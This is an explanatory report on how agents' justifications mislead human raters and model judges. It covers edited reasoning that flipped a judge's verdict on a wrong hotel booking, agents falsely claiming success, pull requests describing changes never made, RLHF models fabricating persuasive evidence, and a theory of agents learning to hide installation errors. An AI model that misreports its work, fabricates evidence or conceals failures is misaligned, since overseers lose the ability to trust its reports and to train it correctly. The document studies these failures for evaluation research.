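# Persuasive justifications that bias human and language-model evaluators of agent outputs

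## How agent work is graded, and where justifications enter

An AI agent is a program built around a language model that carries out a task over many steps, for example by browsing websites or editing code. When it finishes, a grader, either a person or another language model (a model judge), decides whether the work is correct. The grader usually also reads a justification, or explanation, which is any text the agent writes in support of what it did. A good justification helps the grader see why a correct output is correct. But a fluent one can also get a wrong output accepted, and graders often lack the time or evidence to notice the error.

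*Gaming the Judge* (2026), a study of agents that use web browsers, describes an agent asked to find a hot-spring package in Beppu, Japan, from March 30 to April 2, 2025, with breakfast and dinner. The agent clicked March 31 as the check-in date, set the meal filters, opened a hotel page and reported a room at ¥15,325 a night. The model judge, Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash, identified the wrong date and failed the run. The researchers then edited the text the agent had written alongside its clicks, leaving the clicks and screenshots unchanged. They replaced the agent's statement that it needed to select March 30 with a claim that it had done so and that the system had confirmed the date. Gemini passed the edited run.

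In that case the researchers supplied the false claim, but agents also make such claims on their own. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that tried several times to apply a search filter, failed, and then wrote that it had succeeded. The model judge repeated the claim in its reasoning and marked the run a success.

### The record an agent leaves

An agent works in a loop. Software gives the model an observation, such as a screenshot of a web page. The model writes some reasoning and picks an action, and the software carries out the action and returns the next observation. The full record of this loop is the trajectory, which Lù and colleagues write as

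T = {o₁, (r₁, a₁), o₂, (r₂, a₂), …, oₙ}

where each o is an observation, each r a piece of reasoning and each a an action. The browser B produces the next page from the current page and the action alone: oᵢ₊₁ = B(oᵢ, aᵢ). The reasoning r is absent from that equation. It influences which action the model picks, but once the model has picked one, no sentence about the action can change what is on the page. The sentence does stay in the record that the grader reads, which is why the Beppu verdict could flip while the booking stayed wrong.

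A model's chain of thought is the step-by-step reasoning it writes before or alongside its answer or action. Earlier work cited in *Gaming the Judge* found that this reasoning can be a rationalisation after the fact rather than an account of how the model reached its decision.

Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes an agent's trajectory from the outcome, which is the state of the world when the run ends. An agent may finish by saying it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the airline's database.

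### Who grades, and for what

A program can grade work quickly and cheaply when it can inspect the outcome. Anthropic recommends using code-based checks wherever possible, model judges where the task needs more flexibility, and human graders sparingly, for validation.

People grade agent work under different conditions. Paid raters score outputs, often under time pressure. Users press a thumbs-down button or pick the better of two answers, and the feedback they volunteer is sparse and self-selected. Experts are slower and more reliable. The six who labelled 1,302 trajectories for *AgentRewardBench* were researchers of web agents, and when two of them rated the same trajectory, they agreed on whether it had succeeded 89.3% of the time. Labels of this quality serve as ground truth, the best available record of whether an output is correct. Software maintainers also grade agent work when they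 accept or reject code that an agent has submitted.

Expert labels do not scale well. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), which covers agents that operate a whole computer, reports that many researchers use model judges because human grading is expensive. Its trajectories can run to hundreds of steps, and a grader has to follow all of them to know how the agent got to the end.

Developers average the resulting grades into benchmark scores. On WebArena, a set of tasks on websites built to resemble real ones, experts found a success rate of 55.1% for an agent running on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while a judge running on OpenAI's GPT-4o estimated 64.1%. Developers also use grades to select trajectories for further training, or turn them directly into rewards. Wrongly accepting a failed run does more lasting damage in training, because the agent then learns from it as though it were a good example. Sometimes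 the grade is simply someone's decision to use the work.

### Four kinds of justification

The simplest justification is an argument attached to an answer. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had a model pick one of two answers to a question about a long passage and argue for its choice. Graders had three minutes to judge the answer, with access to both the passage and the argument. The passages average about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), more than most people can read in that time, so graders may rely heavily on the argument.

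Reasoning written before the answer can look like a justification, but the model uses it to work out the answer. Not every grader sees this reasoning. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* tells developers who use the company's open models not to show the raw chain of thought to end users, and describes it as material for analysis and safety research. A model judge in a developer's pipeline may therefore read reasoning that a user rating the same answer does not see.

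Agents also comment on their work between actions. OpenAI's published message format for these models has a separate channel where the model can write a short preamble before it calls several tools. A bug report on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, *Errors in chat template compared to spec*, quotes the company's documentation as saying that users should see the preamble but not the chain of thought. The distinction is less clear in web-agent research, where the text before each click contains both reasoning about what to do next and comments on what has happened so far. The rewritten text in the Beppu case also mixed the two.

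An agent writes a final report when it hands over its work. For coding agents, this is the description of a pull request, the usual way to propose a change to a shared codebase. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Gong, Pinna and colleagues, 2026) compared descriptions with code in 23,247 pull requests from five agents. Its scoring rule flagged 406 (1.7%) as badly inconsistent. People also read and sorted 432 partly or wholly inconsistent cases, and the most common fault (45.4%) was a description that claimed changes the agent had not made.

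Reviewers accepted 28.3% of the 406 flagged requests and 80.0% of the others, but one agent, GitHub Copilot, accounts for much of that gap. It submitted 234 of the flagged requests, and reviewers accepted only eight of those. Reviewers accepted most of the flagged requests from the other four agents, about 62% based on Gong and colleagues' counts, compared with a little over 80% of those agents' other requests. Their scoring rule is also rough. In a check against human labels, it missed nearly half of the misaligned descriptions, and about a quarter of its flags were wrong.

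False reports of this kind are probably uncommon, at least in public code. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) found that agents' descriptions were generally consistent with their edits. *How AI Coding Agents Communicate* (2026) found that how an agent presents a change correlates with how reviewers respond, but the study is observational, so simpler changes or better code could explain the link.

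### Why graders see justifications at all

Much agent work has no answer key. Experts can disagree about whether a market survey is comprehensive, and string matching can't settle the question. Even where a key exists, it may be too rigid. One WebArena task asks for the national park closest to the largest city in Maine, and the official check fails an agent that answers "Acadia National Park" in a full sentence instead of giving only the name. Across the benchmarks that Lù and colleagues examined, rule-based checks accepted only 55.9% of the runs that experts considered successful. A person or a model therefore has to judge the work, and needs information on which to base that judgement.

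An agent's actions are hard to grade on their own. In one example from *Gaming the Judge*, an agent performs the action click('147'), and the accompanying text explains that this is the "Go" button that runs a map search. Without that text, a grader has to work this out from the screen. When the researchers removed the agents' original reasoning, the judges recognised a smaller share of the real successes, by as much as 13 percentage points for one model.

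Some judges also have little evidence besides the agent's own account. Several of the designs in *AgentRewardBench* give the judge every thought and action but only the final page, so the judge must rely on that account for anything that happened earlier. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes this as a general limitation of passive judges, which work only from the inputs they receive and cannot obtain missing evidence before they decide. Missing evidence does not explain the Beppu verdict, though, because that judge had all the screenshots.

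### Ratings as a training signal

Grading matters more when the grades are used to train the model. The best-known method for this is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which starts from a model that can already follow instructions.

1. The model produces outputs and people rate them, often by choosing the better of two.
2. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those ratings.
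3. The first model produces new outputs, the reward model scores them, and an optimisation algorithm adjusts the first model so that high-scoring outputs become more likely.

Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the last step as optimising a proxy reward together with a term that limits how far the model moves from its starting point. In symbols, training maximises

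E[R_train(x, y)] − β · D(π, π_init)

where x is the prompt, y the output, π the model in training and π_init the model at the start. D measures how far apart the two models' outputs are, and β sets how much that distance counts.

This expression contains no term for correctness. Wen and colleagues therefore distinguish three rewards. R* is what the developer really wants, such as a correct answer. R_human is the rating a person gives, usually in limited time. R_train is the automatic stand-in for R_human that the algorithm optimises, typically a reward model.

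Their programming task makes the gaps easy to see. R* is 1 if a program passes every test in the benchmark, which has an average of 34 per problem. R_human is the verdict of a student given ten minutes to judge the program; in a pilot, such students wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests for each program. The researchers had too few human ratings to train a reward model, so they imitated the students' testing by setting R_train to 1 if the program passed the two simplest benchmark tests. R_train missed the kinds of errors the students missed, and it correlated more strongly with their verdicts (0.59) than R* did (0.49).

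Reward hacking means raising R_train without improving R*. The older cases that Wen and colleagues list include a boat in a racing game that circled and hit the same target repeatedly, and a summariser that earned high scores on an automatic measure with barely readable text. Anyone who looks at such output can reject it, which limits the harm. The problem is worse when R_train and R_human share a weakness. If raters favour rhetorical arguments, a reward model trained on their ratings will probably favour them too, and optimisation can then produce arguments that raise both scores without improving R*, so that human raters approve bad answers. The same reasoning applies to model raters, and some developers already train web agents on the verdicts of model judges.

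### Counting a grader's mistakes

A single accuracy figure doesn't show how often a grader accepts wrong work, which is the mistake that matters most here. Suppose a grader looks at 100 outputs, 60 right and 40 wrong.

| | Grader accepts | Grader rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output is right | 55 | 5 | 60 |
| Output is wrong | 12 | 28 | 40 |

Recall is the share of right outputs that the grader accepts, here 55 of 60, or 92%. The false positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that it accepts, here 12 of 40, or 30%. The counts are invented, but the rates are close to those of GPT-4o as a judge in *Gaming the Judge* before anyone tampered with the reasoning (recall 91.6%, false positive rate 29.2%). Another OpenAI model, o4-mini, was much stricter, with a recall of 80.2% and a false positive rate of 6.4%.

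Lù and colleagues instead report precision, the share of accepted outputs that are right. In the table that is 55 of 67, or 82%. None of their twelve judges got above 70% overall. Precision depends heavily on how good the agent is. Given 20 right outputs and 80 wrong ones, the same grader would accept about 18 right and 24 wrong, and its precision would drop to around 43%. Recall and the false positive rate don't depend on this mix, so they are better measures of how a justification affects a grader. If both go up once a justification is attached, the grader may only be accepting outputs more readily (a lower decision criterion), without getting better at telling right outputs from wrong ones (its discriminability).

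## When an explanation is evidence that an answer is right

A coherent explanation is evidence that an output is right only so far as right outputs come with such explanations more often than wrong ones do. Suppose that 80% of an agent's right outputs have a coherent explanation and 40% of its wrong outputs do. Dividing 80% by 40% gives the likelihood ratio, here 2. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds the grader started with by this ratio:

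P(right | E) / P(wrong | E) = [P(E | right) / P(E | wrong)] × [P(right) / P(wrong)]

where E means that the output has a coherent explanation. Even odds become 2 to 1, so a 50% chance that the output is right rises to about 67%. A missing explanation is informative too. On the same numbers 20% of right outputs and 60% of wrong ones lack an explanation, and an even chance falls to 25%.

The formula does not include how convincing the explanation feels. If wrong outputs get equally excellent arguments, an excellent argument has a ratio of 1 and should change nobody's mind. Experience with people may mislead graders, because someone who doesn't know an answer often struggles to explain it, whereas a language model can argue fluently for a right or wrong answer.

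The ratio also has to account for what the grader already knows. In the Beppu case, the screenshots showed the wrong check-in date, March 31. The judge therefore needed to estimate how often a run with the wrong date on screen turns out to be correct when the agent claims to have fixed it, rather than how reliable agents' claims are in general.

### What happens when training changes the explanations

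Suppose developers now train the agent on graders' approval, and coherent explanations come to accompany 95% of right outputs and 90% of wrong ones. The ratio of these two rates drops to about 1.06, so seeing an explanation raises a 50% chance that the output is right to only about 51%. A grader who gives explanations the same weight as before still puts that chance at 67% and accepts too many outputs. If the grader accepts every output with a coherent explanation, the false positive rate rises from 40% to 90%.

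The ratio falls so steeply partly because most right outputs already had coherent explanations. Even if all of them did, a rate of 90% among wrong outputs would limit the ratio to 1.11. A grader who knew the new rates would mostly ignore the explanations, so they would do little harm. The harm comes when graders still give explanations the weight that the old rates justified.

Training may also make the agent better at the task. If it raised the share of right outputs from 50% to 70%, an output with an explanation would be right about 71% of the time, so a grader who accepted it would usually be correct. But the explanation would add only about one percentage point to the agent's improved 70% record.

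A grader can look for features other than coherence, and each has its own likelihood ratio. A claim that matches the screenshot is better evidence than one that merely reads well, if wrong outputs fail to match the screenshot more often than they fail to read well. Checking also has limits, because an argument can contain a flaw that nobody manages to find (the obfuscated-arguments problem).

### Separating discernment from readiness to accept

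Signal detection theory measures how well a grader tells right answers from wrong ones (its discriminability) separately from how readily it accepts answers. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, illustrate the need for this with hypnosis, which sometimes improves recall but also increases false memories. Hypnotised people may remember better, or they may just report more memories they are unsure of, and the recall rate alone can't show which.

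The theory assumes that each output leaves the grader with an impression of some strength, and that the grader accepts when the impression exceeds a fixed criterion. Impressions vary. Right outputs make stronger ones on average, but some wrong outputs look good and some right ones look bad, so the two sets of impressions form overlapping bell curves. Discriminability, d′, is the distance between the centres of the curves, measured in standard deviations. The decision criterion, c, is the distance from the point midway between the centres to the grader's cut-off. With H for recall and F for the false positive rate,

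d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

The function z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(80%) is about 0.84 and z(40%) is about −0.25. A d′ of 0 means that the grader can't tell right answers from wrong ones. A negative c means that the grader leans towards accepting answers.

Suppose a grader accepts 80% of right outputs and 40% of wrong ones. When the outputs come with explanations, the same grader accepts 90% of the right ones and about 57% of the wrong ones.

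| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Recall (H) | 80% | 90% |
| False positive rate (F) | 40% | 57% |
| d′ | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| c | −0.29 | −0.73 |
| Accuracy if half the outputs are wrong | 70% | 66% |
| Accuracy if a fifth are wrong | 76% | 80.5% |

The grader still distinguishes right outputs from wrong ones exactly as well as before, but it now accepts both more readily. Its accuracy rises by 10 percentage points on right outputs and falls by 17 on wrong ones, so the change in overall accuracy depends on how many outputs are wrong. Overall accuracy falls when half are wrong and rises when a fifth are, because right outputs then outnumber wrong ones four to one. The break-even point is a little over 36% wrong. An evaluator who tested the grader on a strong agent and tracked only overall accuracy would conclude that explanations had helped.

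Under the theory's assumptions, a grader with a fixed criterion accepts an output whenever the likelihood ratio of its impression exceeds a threshold. In this example, the explanations lower that threshold from about 0.72 to 0.45. The most accurate threshold is the share of wrong outputs divided by the share of right ones, which is 1 for the weak agent, half of whose outputs are wrong, and 0.25 for the strong agent, a fifth of whose outputs are wrong. The explanations therefore make the grader less accurate with the weak agent and more accurate with the strong one. But accuracy counts both kinds of mistake equally. If accepting a wrong output is three times as bad as rejecting a right one, as it might be when the grades feed into training, the best threshold for the strong agent is 0.75. The grader was close to that before the explanations were added, so they make its grading of the strong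 agent worse.

The earlier grader, who accepted anything with a coherent explanation, has a different problem, which is a loss of sensitivity. When the rates go from 80% and 40% to 95% and 90%, d′ falls from 1.1 to about 0.36. This figure is only a rough guide, because an explanation is either there or not, and the bell curves fit such a grader poorly. Asking for more caution could undo a change in the criterion, but it can't restore information that the explanations no longer carry. Stanislaw and Todorov describe the same issue among factory inspectors, who often catch fewer faulty items as a shift goes on. The usual cause is a change in the criterion, and the remedies for that would fail if the inspectors' sensitivity had declined.

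The formulas are just as useful for comparing graders. Based on the rates from *Gaming the Judge*, o4-mini was stricter than GPT-4o (c of about 0.34 against −0.42) and also discriminated better (d′ of about 2.4 against 1.9).

These calculations depend on the two bell curves having the same width, which can be tested only with graded ratings, such as "probably wrong" or "definitely right", and not with accept-or-reject verdicts. If the widths differ, d′ can change when only the grader's readiness to accept has changed. The formulas also fail when a grader accepts all or none of one kind of output, because z is then infinite, so researchers have to adjust such rates slightly before using them. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to model judges and finds mainly a shift in the criterion.

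### Training on what the grader can see

The likelihood ratio shows how much evidence a grader loses if wrong outputs also come with good explanations, but not why training would produce those explanations. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) offers a reason by working out what RLHF selects for when the person giving feedback sees only part of what happened.

The agent passes through a sequence of states s, which earns a total reward, or return, G(s). The person sees only observations of these states, such as the lines of a log file. From the observations, the person forms a belief about which sequences could have occurred and calculates the expected return under that belief, G_obs(s). In the previous section's terms, G corresponds to R*, what the developer really wants, and G_obs corresponds to R_human.

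The person compares pairs of runs and tends to prefer the one with the higher expected return, more consistently when the difference is larger. Lang and colleagues prove that if each state always produces the same observation, unlimited comparisons are enough to determine G_obs up to a constant. RLHF therefore favours the policy (the agent's rule for choosing actions) with the highest average G_obs, written J_obs, whereas the developer wants the policy with the highest average G, written J.

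A person can misjudge a run in either direction:

E⁺ = max(0, G_obs − G), the overestimation error

E⁻ = max(0, G − G_obs), the underestimation error

Lang and colleagues compare the policy that RLHF selects with the policy that is truly best. The selected policy shows deceptive inflation if the person overestimates it more on average (higher average E⁺) and it looks better (higher J_obs). It shows overjustification if the person underestimates it less on average (lower average E⁻) but its work is worse (lower J).

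Their main theorem is that if the selected policy is not truly best, and no truly best policy would look best to the person, the selected policy must show at least one of these. The reason follows from the definitions. G_obs minus G equals E⁺ minus E⁻ for every run, so on average

J_obs = J + (average E⁺) − (average E⁻)

The selected policy has a higher J_obs but a lower J than the best policy. This difference must come from the two error terms, so the selected policy has either more overestimation or less underestimation. The result also applies to direct preference optimisation, a common alternative that trains on comparisons without a separate reward model.

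"Deceptive" here implies nothing about what the agent intends or knows. Scott Emmons, who worked on the paper, told Filan in *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons* that the definition deliberately leaves out the agent's internal reasoning. An agent can meet the definition by finding through trial and error that some behaviour leads people to overrate it, even if it has no idea what people believe.

### A hidden installation error

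In one of the paper's examples, an agent has to install graphics drivers and then CUDA, a software toolkit that needs them. The person sees only the log. Once the drivers are installed, the agent can stop, try to install CUDA with normal logging, or try with error messages suppressed. A successful CUDA installation appears in the log either way, but a failure with errors suppressed leaves no trace. If the log shows only the drivers, the agent may have stopped there or hidden a failure.

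Stopping is worth 1, a successful installation 11 and an openly logged failure −4. A hidden failure is worth −5 if the person's dislike of concealment subtracts one point. Suppose the installation succeeds half the time, and a person who sees only the drivers in the log thinks the agent is equally likely to have stopped there or hidden a failure. The person would value that log at 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−5) = −2. Trying with errors hidden therefore appears to be worth 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−2) = 4.5, but is really worth 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−5) = 3. Normal logging appears to be worth 3.5, which is its real value.

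| What the agent does after installing the drivers | True value (50% success) | How it looks at 50% suspicion | True value (10% success) | How it looks at 90% suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Tries, with normal logging | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Tries, with errors hidden | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

RLHF selects the agent that hides its errors. This is deceptive inflation, because the average overestimate is 1.5, compared with zero for normal logging. RLHF favors hiding errors as long as a silent log looks better than a visible failure, which here means the person's suspicion is below five sixths (about 83%). Above that, it selects the honest agent.

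Suspicion doesn't help when the installation is unlikely to work. At a 10% success rate, the agent should stop after the drivers. But a person who is 90% sure that silence means a hidden failure values stopping at −4.4 and an open attempt at −2.5, which is the attempt's actual value. RLHF therefore picks an agent that openly attempts the installation. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification, because the agent does worse work to prove that it isn't hiding anything.

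No level of suspicion produces the right behaviour at that success rate. Hiding errors always looks better than stopping, because the attempt might visibly succeed, and if it fails it leaves the same log as stopping. RLHF therefore selects concealment below the 83% mark and the pointless installation above it.

In a companion example, the agent installs Python and can then install NumPy, a package for numerical work. Normal logging records nothing when the NumPy installation succeeds. If the person is 90% confident that a silent log means success, RLHF selects an agent that never tries to install NumPy. At 10% confidence, it selects one that prints a long log the person would rather not read. Lang and colleagues also trained small agents on simulated feedback in both examples. The agents' behaviour switched exactly where the theory predicted for CUDA, and matched the theory in all but four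 of the settings tried for NumPy.

### How much better beliefs would help

If the person knew the agent's exact policy and reasoned perfectly about it, J_obs would equal J and both problems would disappear. Lang and colleagues consider this unrealistic, and the agent is still changing while people rate it. Filan points out that the person's beliefs also affect which agent training produces. Someone who expects deception may get overjustification, while someone who expects honesty may get deception, so the person's beliefs have to match an agent that depends partly on those beliefs. The grader with the outdated likelihood ratio has a similar problem, because that ratio was learned from an agent that training has since replaced.

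Developers might instead account for the person's beliefs when interpreting their feedback. Lang and colleagues tried this in four simulated cases where ordinary RLHF had failed. The corrected method found the best policy in three, though they attributed one of those successes to luck. Even a perfect account of the person's beliefs can leave their goal undetermined. In the CUDA example, a successful installation looks the same whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so no amount of feedback on the logs can reveal how the person values a success with suppressed errors relative to one without.

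Overjustification may be the more tolerable failure. Emmons described it to Filan as a tax on caution, and saw some hope in RLHF also rewarding an agent for telling people what it did well. An agent that overjustified its answers would spend effort on long reports and displays of checking at the expense of the task. An evaluator who worried only about false claims would miss this wasted effort, because everything in the report could be true.

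### From hidden logs to written claims

The theorem does not directly cover an agent that writes its own account of its work, because Lang and colleagues assume that what the person sees depends only on the state of the environment. They set aside the case where an AI system tells people the outcome of its actions. One can extend the setup by counting the agent's text as part of the state. Writing "the installation succeeded" is then an action that changes what the person sees, and it takes the agent very little effort. Whether it raises G_obs depends on how much the person believes it.

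Partial observation also only approximately describes a grader who has all the evidence but fails to use it, like the judge in the Beppu case. Emmons said that limited reasoning partly motivated the work, since a fact that a person lacks the time to derive is in effect hidden from them, but the paper proves nothing specific about limited reasoning. It also assumes that people calculate expected values over complete histories of the environment, which real raters do not do.

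The theory predicts that where approval and correctness differ, training on approval should favour whatever makes wrong work look better, or makes right work look right even if it has some drawback. If explanations do this, they should become more common among wrong outputs, and graders who don't adjust should accept more of those outputs. Recall may well rise at the same time, which would make the change hard to see in an accuracy figure.

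This analysis can't predict the size of the effect. The explanation rates at the start of this section are invented, and the outcome of the CUDA example flips when the person's suspicion goes from 80% to 85%, a difference very hard to measure in a real rater. The theorem describes the policy that is best according to unlimited feedback. Actual training uses limited feedback and penalises the model for moving far from its starting point, so it may stop well short of that policy. To know how much graders lose in practice, researchers have to train models on approval and check the accepted outputs against ground truth.

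## The experiment on training with human approval, and its re-analysis

Wen and colleagues ran the best-known experiment of this kind and published it at ICLR 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. They trained small language models on stand-ins for human approval, then paid people to grade outputs from before and after the training. The graders approved more of the trained models' outputs, including far more of the wrong ones, even though the models had become no more accurate. In December 2025, three other researchers who had reviewed the code argued that the setup left the model trained on reading comprehension with little to learn except how to persuade.

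The original paper calls the effect U-Sophistry, where U stands for unintended. In earlier experiments, researchers had made models misleading on purpose by telling them to deceive people, fine-tuning them to write vulnerable code whenever a trigger appeared in the prompt, or using a reward designed to be exploitable. Wen and colleagues call these cases I-Sophistry, for intended, and present their own training as standard, innocuous practice. The later dispute is mostly about whether that description is accurate.

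### Models and rewards

The reading questions come from QuALITY, a dataset of long passages with multiple-choice questions. Three to five people working without a time limit determined the correct answer to each question. Of the four options, Wen and colleagues kept only the correct one and the most popular wrong one, and the model had to pick one of these and argue for it.

For reading, the researchers first fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta with about seven billion parameters, on 531 examples of answers with arguments. For programming, they fine-tuned Deepseek-Coder-7B, a model of similar size built for code, on 2,148 reference solutions from APPS, a benchmark of algorithmic problems. These two fine-tuned models are the starting points ("before") in every comparison (π_init earlier).

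Both models were then trained with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm that keeps each update small and is commonly used for the last step of RLHF. Training used 8,525 reading questions and 2,165 programming problems.

The experiment had three versions of R_train, the automatic stand-in for human ratings. Two were reward models for the reading task:

- The task-specific reward model learned from people's verdicts on answers to QuALITY questions, each with an argument by a person or by OpenAI's GPT-4.
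- The general reward model learned from 38,716 comparisons on Chatbot Arena, a public site where users enter a prompt and pick the better of two models' replies. Developers widely use these votes to compare models, so this version is the closer of the two to ordinary practice.

In programming, R_train was the two-test check described earlier. Its correlation with a student's verdict (0.59) was almost as high as the correlation between two students' verdicts (0.63).

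### The human graders

Wen and colleagues hired 45 people through Upwork, a freelance marketplace, to grade the reading answers, and 20 people, mainly computer science and electronic engineering students, to grade the programs. Everyone first graded ten practice items. The researchers then dropped reading graders who were very inaccurate, especially those who agreed with whatever the model argued, and programming graders who were careless or seemed to be submitting ChatGPT's work. That left 35 reading graders, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, and 10 programming graders. Paid raters who haven't been screened this way might well do worse.

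For each task, graders judged outputs for 250 questions, from before and after training, without knowing which model had produced them. No grader saw the same question twice. Reading graders had the passage and three minutes, and programming graders had ten minutes and could run their own tests. Graders reported how confident they were that the output was right (0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%). Anything above 50% counted as approval, so an unsure grader who answered 50% counted as rejecting the output. Graders earned more for correct verdicts, for example $3 instead of $1.50 for a reading question.

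The old and new models were both right or both wrong on 200 of the 250 questions, in balanced numbers, and only one was right on the other 50. The researchers reweighted the verdicts to estimate approval, correctness and error rates for the normal mix of questions. They calculated false positive rates only on questions that both models had got wrong, so any rise can't come from the new model getting different questions wrong.

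### More approval, but no more correct answers

| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Change in correctness | little change | −1.8 points | little change |
| Graders' error rate, before → after | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False positive rate, before → after | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

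The general-reward figures from Wen and colleagues can be used to work out whether the extra approval went to right or wrong outputs. Let a be the change, in percentage points, in the share of outputs that were right and accepted, and b the change in the share that were wrong and accepted. Approval rose by 9.4 points, so a + b = 9.4. The share of right outputs fell by 1.8 points, so the share that were right and rejected changed by −1.8 − a. Errors are wrong outputs accepted and right outputs rejected, and their share rose by 7.4 points, so b − 1.8 − a = 7.4. Solving the two equations gives a = 0.1 and b = 9.3, so almost all the extra approval went to wrong outputs.

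The other two columns show a similar pattern if correctness stayed about the same. In programming, nearly all the extra approval again went to wrong outputs. With the task-specific reward, approval rose by about 11 points for wrong answers and fell by about 5 for right ones.

The graders accepted more wrong answers but not noticeably more right ones. If they had only become more willing to accept answers, they would have accepted noticeably more of both. The change was therefore mainly a loss of discriminability, the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, and not just a lower decision criterion. Asking the graders to be stricter would not have fixed it.

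The reading graders were wrong over 40% of the time even before RLHF, when guessing between the two options would have been wrong half the time. After training with the task-specific reward, they were wrong more than half the time. The experiment therefore shows what happens to people who are already near the limit of what they can check in three minutes. The programming graders started with a lower error rate, but it still rose by more than 14 points.

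The sizes of these effects are less certain than the reported decimal places imply. If the balanced sample was evenly split, each false positive rate comes from about 100 questions. With one verdict per output, each increase would have a margin of error of roughly 13 points. The observed increases of 18 to 24 points exceed that margin, but the true increases could be much smaller or larger.

Error rates rose for most graders, not just a gullible few. Wen and colleagues compared each person's error rate on the two models' outputs and found that it went up for 71% of graders with the task-specific reward, 76% with the general reward and 90% in programming. The average increase was statistically significant in all three cases, though only just in programming (p = 0.049), which had ten graders.

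The graders also did not put less effort into evaluating the trained model's outputs. Reading graders used the full three minutes on both models' answers. Programming graders spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds versus 540) and wrote slightly more tests, which were also more varied.

Confidence changed differently in each task. Reading graders more often said they were 100% sure of a wrong answer. Programming graders mostly moved to 75%, which Wen and colleagues attribute to graders knowing that hard programs often contain bugs. The pay scheme discouraged graders from choosing 50%, so these figures aren't true probabilities.

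### Training on correct answers instead

Wen and colleagues also trained both models on R* itself to see whether the imperfect reward was responsible. People then graded outputs for 160 of the 250 questions.

Correctness improved this time, while approval rose only slightly or fell. The false positive rate increased much less than it had with R_train. The programming graders also became more confident and better calibrated: their confidence more closely matched how often they were right.

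The graders' responses in this comparison are harder to interpret. The reward depended only on the chosen option, so nothing in training improved the arguments, and graders often found them unconvincing and answered "unsure". Such a model misleads fewer people, but it also fails to convince them when it is right. The run still shows that RLHF with a different reward need not have the same effect, and that the researchers' training code could raise accuracy when the reward favored accuracy.

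### How the wrong answers became convincing

The reading model made up evidence both before and after RLHF, but the evidence became more convincing. Before RLHF it was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant to the answer, and graders noticed. On a question about the effect of redirecting funds to open-access journals, both versions picked the same wrong answer. The original model defended it with generalities about publishers having more money to invest, while the trained model gave what looked like quotations, including named economists and estimates of the gains to the British and American economies. Wen and colleagues classify this evidence as fabricated, but a grader agreed with the trained model and cited the statistics as a reason.

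Real quotations can mislead too. In another example, the question was whether a group of characters in a science-fiction story were robots or aliens. Both versions of the model wrongly chose aliens and quoted lines from the story. A grader pointed out that the original model's quotation didn't rule out robots, but the trained model's quotations persuaded a grader that it had supplied the necessary evidence. Checking that the quotations were genuine would not have been enough, because the problem was which lines the model had chosen.

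Training also made the arguments more consistent, which removed some useful evidence that an answer was wrong. The original model sometimes started by defending one option and ended up defending the other, which gave graders an easy reason to reject its answer. The trained model generally stuck to its choice, and its errors in causal reasoning were subtler.

The programming results have less to do with justifications, since the model submitted only code. After training, its wrong programs often passed all of the three to five tests that a grader wrote, whereas the original model's wrong programs typically failed the first test. In one case, the trained model's program passed the grader's tests and the original model's did not, although the trained model's program passed 26.8% of the benchmark's own tests and the original model's passed 58.3%.

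The trained model's wrong programs were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions (small named pieces that each do one job) and more complicated branching. Graders who couldn't follow the logic had to rely on tests, and the model's training had rewarded passing simple tests. The trained model also made fewer of the mistakes that graders look for first. For a problem about giving change to a queue of cinema customers, the original model's program could try to read an entry before the start of the list, and the grader spotted this immediately. The trained model's program was also wrong, but it didn't have this error and passed all five of the grader's tests.

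### A detector that did not carry over

A detector that uses the model's internal activity, known as a probe, might spot wrong outputs that people miss. Researchers at Anthropic had built one for a "sleeper agent", a model that they had fine-tuned to write flawed code when a trigger appears. The probe is based on the difference between the model's internal activity when it answers yes and when it answers no to a question about whether it is a helpful AI. It measures how far the activity on a new output points in the direction of that difference.

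This method achieved an AUROC of 99.3% on the sleeper agent. AUROC is the probability that a detector ranks a randomly chosen bad output as more suspicious than a randomly chosen good one, so guessing would score 50%. Wen and colleagues made the probe more flexible by training a small neural network on the activity, searched over its settings and reported the best score. Even that score was little better than guessing on their RLHF-trained model.

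They conclude that planted deception is a poor test for detectors meant to catch unplanned deception. The result may also have a simpler explanation. A sleeper agent switches between two modes of behaviour, which can leave a clear internal trace. A model that gets a program wrong because the problem is too hard may have no internal sign of the error for a probe to find. The result doesn't show that the model knew it was misleading anyone.

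### What the re-analysis found in the code

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll re-examined the experiment in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2025). They had wanted to build on it by replacing human feedback with AI feedback. They posted their findings on the forum LessWrong, and a version later appeared in the ICLR 2026 blogpost track.

When Chandna and colleagues ran the original reading code with the general reward, they reproduced the pattern Wen and colleagues had reported: the reward went up while accuracy fell somewhat. But they noticed that their trained models gave the same letter almost every time. About 98% of the answers were A in some runs and B in others. Even the released starting model, before any RLHF, answered B 88.5% of the time.

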